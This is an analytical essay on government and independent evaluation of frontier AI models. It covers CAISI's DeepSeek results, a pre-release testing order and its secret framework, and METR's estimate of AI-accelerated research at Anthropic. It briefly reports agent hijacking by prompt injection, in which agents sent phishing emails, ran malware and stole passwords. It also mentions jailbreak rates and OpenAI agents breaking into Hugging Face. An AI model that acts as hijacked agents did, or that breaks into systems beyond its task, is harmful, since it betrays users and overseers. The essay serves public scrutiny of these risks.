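On 30 September 2025 CAISI released an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1). It compared them with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built privately with universities and other agencies. NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, gives these main results.

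| Subject | Finding |
| --- | --- |
| Ability | The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance on 13 benchmarks |
| Agent hijacking | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaking | With a common technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for American models |
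| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives |

Agent hijacking is prompt injection aimed at an AI agent. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

Only the hijacking and jailbreaking results are about safety in the usual sense. NIST presented them alongside the commercial results, writing that DeepSeek lagged in "performance, cost, security and adoption". Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, said that the report showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested three models from one foreign company, which can't support a conclusion about foreign AI in general. Its researchers cautioned that their findings were preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST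 Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

CAISI's assignment mixed security with trade rivalry from the start. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the agency to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models and to assess the state of international competition. CAISI is also the American AI industry's main government contact for voluntary testing. Even a test that is fair to DeepSeek can give readers a lopsided picture if the agency routinely publishes the weaknesses of only one country's models.

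The political results are the easiest to dispute. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) says the test used a dataset of "politically sensitive questions". Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm whose blog criticised the evaluation as political, complained that CAISI had not said which narratives it tested or how it judged their accuracy. NIST's summary includes neither detail. Deciding whether an answer about politics is misleading takes more judgment than checking whether an agent sent a phishing email, and CAISI works for a government that is a party to many of the disputes.

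The security gap is harder to dismiss, though the headline figure for hijacking is only a ratio. A twelvefold difference could mean 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%, and a company choosing a model would want to know which. The jailbreaking result includes both rates, and 94% against 8% is too large a gap to be a quirk of scoring. This gap matters most to a business that offers the model to customers. Even a rate of 8% would have given little protection against a skilled attacker, who could download DeepSeek's model and train it to stop refusing.

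### What others could repeat

Outsiders could repeat much of this work, with the private benchmarks as the main exception. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run the exact version that CAISI tested. Most of the American models were available only through their developers, who can change or withdraw them. The full report describes the benchmarks and defines how CAISI counted each model's computing budget. CAISI had explained its approach to testing for hijacking in an earlier NIST post about tests of a Claude model. Those tests used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel agency, the messaging service Slack and a bank.

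CAISI's later evaluation reports were more useful to researchers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, includes the model's settings, the computing budget for each agent test and 95% intervals for the overall scores. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it had set the model up properly, and it committed to its benchmarks before seeing any scores.

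According to DeepSeek's figures, V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put the gap at about eight months. Some of the individual scores show where the disagreement came from.

| Benchmark | Access to the questions | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 91% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 95% | 96% |
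| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Taken from a university's training platform | 46% | 32%, estimated from a subset |
| PortBench (software) | Not public | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Shared with a few third parties | 63% | 46% |

V4 nearly matched Opus 4.6 on the public tests but was 16 or 17 points behind on the two that CAISI considers uncontaminated. One would expect this gap if DeepSeek had trained on questions resembling the public ones. But V4 was also 14 points behind on the hacking challenges, which CAISI does not class as uncontaminated, so it may instead be weaker at the kinds of tasks that developers' reports tend to leave out.

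The eight-month figure also depends on a statistical choice. CAISI gave each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, assumed that the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))), and fitted these values to the scores of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. On the published scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on the same task would be about 12 times as high. CAISI gave equal weight to each of five fields, so in the V4 results the single abstract reasoning benchmark counted as much as three mathematics contests together. CAISI published the weights, so readers can see that a different weighting could make the gap shorter or longer.

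Some later findings favoured the Chinese models. CAISI reported that V4 was cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which reversed the 2025 result on cost. NIST's *CAISI Assessment* of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, found that publicly available attacks never hijacked it and that it was probably more resistant than other open-weight models. An agency that only wanted to disparage Chinese AI would be unlikely to have published these results. The criticism seems fairer when applied to the choice of which models to test and to Lutnick's statement than to the measurements.

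### A voluntary order and a forced withdrawal

In 2026 the government turned its attention to American models and published much less detail. In May, President Trump planned to sign an order on testing in front of invited technology executives, but the White House cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported that the cancellation followed phone calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and others. Twelve days later the president signed a version that cut the period of early government access from 90 days to 30.

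*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. The testing process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects military networks, decides which models qualify. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom officials and developers would choose together. The order adds that nothing in its section on these measures authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

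Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had been on sale for three days. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit later filed in court. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it had to shut the models down for everyone worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein.

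According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, the government's grounds included a disagreement over a jailbreak that adversaries might exploit. Britain's AISI had found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 earlier that year, and OpenAI released both. Anthropic's models may have been more dangerous once jailbroken, but outsiders had no published standard for which jailbreaks justify a withdrawal. The classified threshold probably didn't exist yet either, since the agencies had until August to set it.

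The legal basis was also doubtful. No government had previously used this export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers the export regulations a poor fit, and notes that the administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights. The government first let a limited group of unnamed trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the models the next day.

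OpenAI had meanwhile announced GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default" (RANE, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The general launch followed on 9 July. Later that month, Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model (Forlini, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

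### Why critics call it licensing

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, Adam Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". Conner works at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, which published his earlier version of the argument in August as *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step created a licence, but argues that the government now influences which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. After what happened to Anthropic, a developer that receives a "request" has to consider what might happen if it refuses. Conner points out that OpenAI agreed to its limited launch two weeks later. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", which most people would call a permit.

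People with quite different politics reached the same view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June order, despite its wording, set up involuntary preapproval. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought the GPT-5.6 case settled whether the government had singled out Anthropic. That was a natural question because the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February and wanted to designate it a "supply chain risk".

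The label fits the events of June and July well, though two companies are a small sample. OpenAI said it was cooperating, and nobody has yet tested the framework by openly refusing to take part. The arrangement is worse than licensing in one respect, since an ordinary licence comes with published criteria, an application procedure and usually a right of appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the June withdrawal to an "arbitrary, post-hoc system", but notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Conner also acknowledges that another administration might have acted against Mythos.

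A government that can delay a launch may also ask for things unrelated to safety. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that officials could first ask to see a model's hazards and then use their leverage to restrict speech. Nothing public shows that this has happened, though published criteria would make it easier to notice.

### Sixty pages withheld

The administration finished its framework by the deadline. On 4 August it reviewed the text at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The day before, an official had said that the framework was unclassified but that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" it. The companies under review could therefore read rules that their customers, smaller competitors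 and Congress could not see.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026). The request also covered the names of the participants and the legal authority for the programme, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September after the agencies produced nothing.

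In mid-September the White House science office released 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The pages revealed little except that two senior officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government, but in November The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials had still declined to produce the key documents.

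The government refused to release the records in a letter dated 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that the government had to attach, which describes each record without revealing its contents.

| Records withheld | Pages | Main grounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, cybersecurity law, internal deliberation |
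| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security, cybersecurity law, commercial confidentiality |

The framework listed in this index is seven pages long, a third the length of CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, so it probably describes a procedure and leaves the tests to the classified process. The government cited the draft order as its record on legal authority, which suggests that it has no separate document explaining that authority. The 28 messages date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were approving partners regularly. They chose these partners from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence.

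The national security exemption covers classified information, but the official said in August that the framework was unclassified. Parts of it may be classified, or the government may have classified it later. No court seems to have ruled on the question.

### What secrecy removes and what it may protect

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 is a useful comparison because it also relied on secret test questions.

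| Guarantee | CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 | The classified tests and unpublished framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defined construct | Named benchmarks in five fields | "Advanced cyber capabilities", with no public definition |
| Comparison or baseline | American models on the same tests | Unknown |
| Full elicitation | Recommended settings and stated computing budgets | Up to 30 days of access, but no account of the effort |
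| Stated uncertainty | 95% intervals for overall scores | Unknown |
| Threshold fixed in advance | No threshold, but tests chosen beforehand | A secret threshold, set on an unknown date |
| Reproducibility | Good for public tests, poor for private ones | None for outsiders |
| Independence of the tester | No stake in DeepSeek, but an interest in American leadership | No stake in sales, but a government with its own disputes with developers |
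| Complete reporting | Results for every test in the chosen set | Nothing public |

A secret threshold can still constrain the officials who use it, as long as they set it before testing and have to stick to it. Outsiders, including investors, can't tell whether they did. Anthropic lost its two most advanced models for 19 days, five months before it sold shares to the public, and nobody outside a small group could estimate how likely this was to happen again.

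Protect Democracy argues that the secrecy also slows safety research. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI and METR each published a detailed account within about six weeks. Companies and evaluators are now designing tests and safeguards for this kind of failure without knowing whether the government's review covers it. The wording of the June order suggests that it might not, because the classified benchmarks measure hacking ability, which a model can have without any tendency to escape from a test. Some developers' own staff may not know either, since a critic quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* points out that most of them have no security clearance.

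There are good reasons to keep the questions secret. A developer can't train on questions it has never seen, and the results for V4 suggest how much this can matter. The NSA also presumably knows of software flaws and methods of attack that are not public, and its testers could check whether a model discovers them. This would measure danger much better than a set of old puzzles, but publishing such a test would reveal the flaws to attackers.

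A classified test can still expose its questions to the developer. CAISI was able to run DeepSeek V4 on hardware it controlled because the weights were public. If officials test an American company's closed model through the company's servers, the company could record every prompt. To keep the questions fully secret from the company, officials would need a copy of the weights or an arrangement like the encrypted test that Google DeepMind tried in August.

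Neil Chilson, of the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". This is a sensible distinction. The government could publish how many models it has reviewed, which versions it tested, whether it set the threshold beforehand and how a company can contest a decision, all without revealing a test question. Whether to publish the names of trusted partners is harder to decide, because the names come from companies' customer lists and could show attackers whom to target.

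Secrecy also hides gaps in coverage. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as applying to models whose developers do not release their code. That would leave out open-weight models, for which testing before release matters most. The Daily Signal reported in August that the administration was considering adding them.

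### Britain's reliance on consent

Britain's AI Security Institute publishes some of its results, including weaknesses in its own tests, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview. But it can examine a model before release only if the developer agrees.

In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). The article also reported fears in Britain that only the US government would review the most advanced models. American rules may have contributed to Anthropic's decision. The June order envisages the US government having a model for a period before any other trusted partner does. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which the seven withheld pages might answer. If it does, Anthropic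 had less choice than its British critics imply.

When a developer refuses to submit a model, the public loses more in Britain than it would in the United States, because the British institute might have published its findings. Refusals also make the institute's published results less representative. If developers submit only the models they are confident about, the results will make the models on the market look better than they are. This has not always happened. Anthropic submitted Mythos Preview and OpenAI submitted GPT-5.5, and the institute reported alarming results for both.

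The institute could reduce the problem by listing every model it asked to test, whether it got access in time, and whether it got the final version. Readers could then distinguish a refusal from a test that was still under way. Developers might resent the list and cooperate less, which is a real risk because the institute has no legal right to see their next model.

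## One estimate for four audiences: AI-accelerated research at Anthropic

In August 2026, shortly before declining to submit its latest model to the British institute, Anthropic let a small team from the nonprofit METR start examining its internal records. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If a model helps build its successor, a company could move from one level of danger to the next faster than anyone can test for it, and much of that could happen before a launch. By mid-November, Anthropic and METR had described this same speedup to outside evaluators, the public, policymakers and investors in noticeably different words.

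### A threshold at twice the old rate

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force since July 2026, which has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

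This threshold concerns how fast the whole company is progressing, unlike Anthropic's biological thresholds, which concern what one model can do. Nobody can measure company-wide progress by testing a model. Someone has to choose a scale for progress and an earlier period to compare with, then decide how much of the change to credit to AI. The words "expect" and "plausible" also make the threshold easier to meet than it first appears, because Anthropic can cross it without having seen its progress double.

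The next table shows how the wording changed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes both versions of the August report, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the filing of 2 November.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Main readers | What it states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August | Anthropic's private risk report | Staff and METR | "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
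| 14 August | Anthropic's public risk report | The public | Research is significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| 2 November | Amended share-sale filing | Investors | Anthropic "may imminently meet" its definition |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | Researchers and policymakers | Progress is probably about twice as fast, with high uncertainty |
| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | Researchers and policymakers | Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold |
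| 10 November | Later amended filing | Investors | Anthropic has met the threshold, based on what it expects |

### What METR had already criticised in February

Anthropic publishes risk reports on the catastrophic harm its models could cause. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed the argument and did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion".

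Many of the problems were in a survey that asked Anthropic staff how they used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Its own earlier research had found that people answer such surveys badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Apart from the survey, the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before fully automating it.

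METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 supported this conclusion, and there were no public reports of the model automating any important field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the February report alone. Even if the conclusion was true, the same argument could fail for the next model.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report also relied heavily on evidence outsiders could not see, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence in other work for Anthropic, but it did not review whether the company was right to leave it out.

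### Two versions of the August report

The 186-page public version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before, because its best tests of research tasks had saturated. The company therefore had to rely more on indirect signs of acceleration, such as trends in its models' scores.

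The public heard a fairly simple message. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to Anthropic's products. It also reported that AI had made research significantly faster but, in the company's view, not yet twice as fast.

The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. The private version also included the sentence about plausibly exceeding 2, which the public version left out. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

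Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a long report. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a close reading by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, found that Anthropic's report revealed much new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to disclose. But a reader could not have guessed from the public sentence how close to the threshold Anthropic thought it was.

### How METR arrived at about 2

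METR's team spent eleven weeks on the question, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The main published measurement uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. Like the scale CAISI used for DeepSeek V4, the index lets researchers compare models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic has its own version, AECI, which includes scores for models it has never released.

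METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year afterwards. The acceleration would be 19/10 = 1.9, which is METR's main result, and the company would have made nearly two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

| Analysis | Estimated acceleration |
| --- | --- |
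| Main analysis, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR team's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |

The 95% interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Under other assumptions about that distribution, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A reader who saw only the interval would be too confident that there had been a large acceleration.

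A ratio also depends as much on the earlier period as on the recent one, and Anthropic's progress had been relatively slow for a time before late 2025. If the invented index had normally risen by 13 points a year, and the 10-point rise came from an unusually slow period, the same 19 points would be an acceleration of only about 1.5. The lower result for all developers raises a similar doubt. METR's two possible explanations for it were that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

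METR's earlier period, from March 2024 to October 2025, doesn't quite match Anthropic's threshold either. The baseline in the threshold is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic had a faster stretch at some other time, its acceleration under the threshold's definition would be lower than METR's figure. If AI was already helping noticeably by mid-2025, the true figure could be higher.

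Access to unreleased models made a difference here. With public models alone, a sceptic could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress had then gone back to its usual pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that this explanation no longer works once the internal models are included. They raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.)

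METR used the dates when most employees got access to models, because a model can launch months later or never. This addresses one problem with reports tied to launches.

The team then had to decide how much of the acceleration came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at that point, but Anthropic's staff had no agreed view.

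Taken literally, the 80% means that AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times its old level, since 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. This is below 2, but Anthropic's definition seems to require only that AI be a plausible cause of the doubling, not that it account for all of it. Two people could accept all of METR's numbers and still disagree about whether AI had "doubled" the company's progress.

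Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to messier work. METR limited its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", while Anthropic's threshold refers to capabilities overall. Cotra nevertheless read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

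### How "less than 2" can be accurate and misleading

METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers of the August report than "less than two". The estimate of 1.97 was only 1.5% below the threshold, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements.

If the uncertainty around 1.97 was about as wide as the interval METR later gave for its own estimate, the chance that the true figure was above 2 would have been roughly 47%. This is only an illustration, and Anthropic's belief that its estimate was more likely too high would lower that chance. But the chance would still be far from zero, and a reader of the public sentence would probably have assumed it was close to zero.

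"Not yet by a factor of 2" also addresses only half of the first condition, because the threshold applies if Anthropic either observes a doubling or expects one. A company at 1.97 whose models' improvement is still speeding up has good reason to expect 2 soon. Anthropic could have reported the central estimate and its range, then separately stated what it expected from its next models.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls the company's early-warning threshold. These two conclusions are compatible, since an early warning should come before the danger is high.

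In 2025, Anthropic had applied stronger biological safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were necessary. By that standard, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor" would have been enough to act in August. The threshold for accelerated research has a different rule, so Anthropic did not necessarily break its policy. But readers who remembered Opus 4 might reasonably have taken the company's silence to mean it had ruled out the doubling.

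Commercial secrecy is a weak explanation for the omission. Figures on training methods could help a competitor, but saying that a doubling was plausible would have revealed very little. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk probably wouldn't have helped readers, because the public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate.

### Twice or twelve times as fast

Researchers can also estimate how much faster AI makes them. In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even when researchers work faster, their experiments may still have to wait for computing time, and may all fail.

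Cotra argues that the 12 and the 2 may nevertheless be consistent. In this argument, a model's overall capability depends on the computing power used in training and on better algorithms, which let a developer do more with the same computing power. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve by more than a factor of two to double the overall rate. When algorithms accounted for a share *s* of earlier progress, the required acceleration is

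(1 + *s*) / *s*,

which is 3 if the share was a half and 2.5 if it was two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of improvement in algorithms grows with the square root of labour. To make algorithms improve two to three times as fast with the same experiments, AI would have to multiply the researchers' work by 4 to 9 (2² to 3²). New ideas also get harder to find, which raises the requirement. Cotra's rough final estimate is 10, close to the 12 from the polls.

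The match is limited evidence because the required multiplier depends heavily on the assumed importance of labour. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, AI would have to multiply labour by only about 2.8 to 5.2, but if it mattered half as much, the range would be 8 to 27. The figure of 12 also comes from the kind of self-report that METR had warned about in February. The calculation does show why a company should define "faster". Anthropic could truthfully tell customers that its researchers work many times faster and regulators that its models are improving at less than twice the old rate.

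### Who could change or cut METR's reports

Anthropic gave METR a great deal of access but always kept some control over what METR could publish. That control varied from one piece of work to the next.

| METR's work in 2026 | Anthropic's rights over the text | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summary for the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card, 1 September | Review and edit it | METR approved the final text |
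| Review of the August report's section on misalignment, 20 October | Veto it or redact any part | Anthropic redacted nothing |
| Assessment and review of accelerated research, 5 November | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR (2026) based its September summary mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, but also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they made only minor changes after feedback from Anthropic and did not alter their conclusions.

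Anthropic thus removed nothing from the October review, even though it had the broadest rights then. That review drew solely on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic removed the most from the November assessment, in which METR looked deepest, using data on training, unreleased models and the causes of the acceleration. A report may have no redactions because the evaluators saw little that the company wanted to hide.

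METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and to disclose where redactions mattered. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and took no payment, but it used free computing credits from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

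Readers cannot see much of the reasoning about what caused the acceleration and whether it would continue. METR reported no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are also hidden, according to Cotra. A regulator would perhaps most want to check these two findings, since one fast year is much less worrying if the next is likely to be slow.

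According to METR, Anthropic said it redacted the confidential details because they could help its competitors speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, gave the same reason and argued that the details were commercially sensitive, but acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

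Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since anyone who worries about AI development moving too fast should not want the company to publish instructions for speeding it up. But they also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so outsiders can't tell how much of the secrecy is for safety. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report, and backed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full evidence. A confidential report to a regulator would serve the same purpose. The European code, for example, normally requires developers to send the AI Office their model reports without redactions.

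Such a report would not help researchers improve the methods. In September, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of loss-of-control risk was too young for auditors to simply verify companies' claims. There are no settled methods for measuring this risk, so researchers need to see the evidence to develop standards. Cotra considered the November assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, but had to trust colleagues on much of the evidence.

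An earlier METR project was more open about its evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of whether AI agents might escape control inside companies. METR wrote that, apart from cases noted in the report, none of the companies had redacted information important to its conclusions. That study had a different subject, though, and evidence about security failures may be less useful to a competitor than evidence about how to do research faster.

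METR also depended on Anthropic for its measurements. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. METR interpreted the data independently, but its main measurement included no separate set of benchmark scores for readers who distrust Anthropic's. Readers can still usefully criticize the methods in the public part, because METR reported its alternative analyses as well as the one that gave 1.9.

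### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October Anthropic turned this kind of access into a continuing arrangement. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It wants evaluators to have relevant expertise and hold no shares in Anthropic. Its other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

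OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays.

| | Anthropic's arrangement with METR | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
| --- | --- | --- |
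| Evaluators | Six staff from one organisation | Four organisations |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Company's control over publication | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redactions of confidential information and requests for delay |

Anthropic's design seems better for finding problems nobody thought to look for, because employee-like access lets evaluators follow leads across the company. OpenAI's design uses several teams, which may notice different things and are less likely to all make the same mistake. But four teams with separate scopes could all miss a problem that falls between those scopes.

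METR now works inside both companies, which could eventually let it compare their rates of progress on the same scale, provided both allow it to publish the result. Much of what the public knows about the two companies may therefore also depend on one nonprofit's judgment and its continued access to both. Neither announcement gives evaluators a legal right to remain if a company no longer wants them there.

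Whether a redaction is narrow depends on what it removes as well as how many words it covers. The November redactions left METR's conclusions intact but removed most of the best evidence for them. Companies would find it harder to remove evidence this way if a rule required them to replace each deleted finding with a range, or with a neutral summary approved by the evaluators.

### What investors learned, and when

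Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before selling shares to the public, appeared on 26 October. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found that the company's core business plan was to have AI help build better AI, and that Anthropic warned it would lose to its rivals if it failed. Mowshowitz also thought Anthropic played down the danger and tried to sound like a normal company.

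For investors, accelerated research was both a risk and a reason to buy. A shareholder might read a doubling as evidence that the plan was working, while a regulator might see a need for more safeguards. This makes it harder to guess whether Anthropic would have wanted to overstate or understate the estimate, since overstating it could attract buyers but also lead to regulation and public alarm.

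The amended filing of 2 November, made 80 days after the public risk report and three days before METR's assessment, added the statement that Anthropic might "imminently meet" its threshold. Another amendment on 10 November stated that Anthropic had met the threshold, based on its expectations and overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The company sold its shares the following week.

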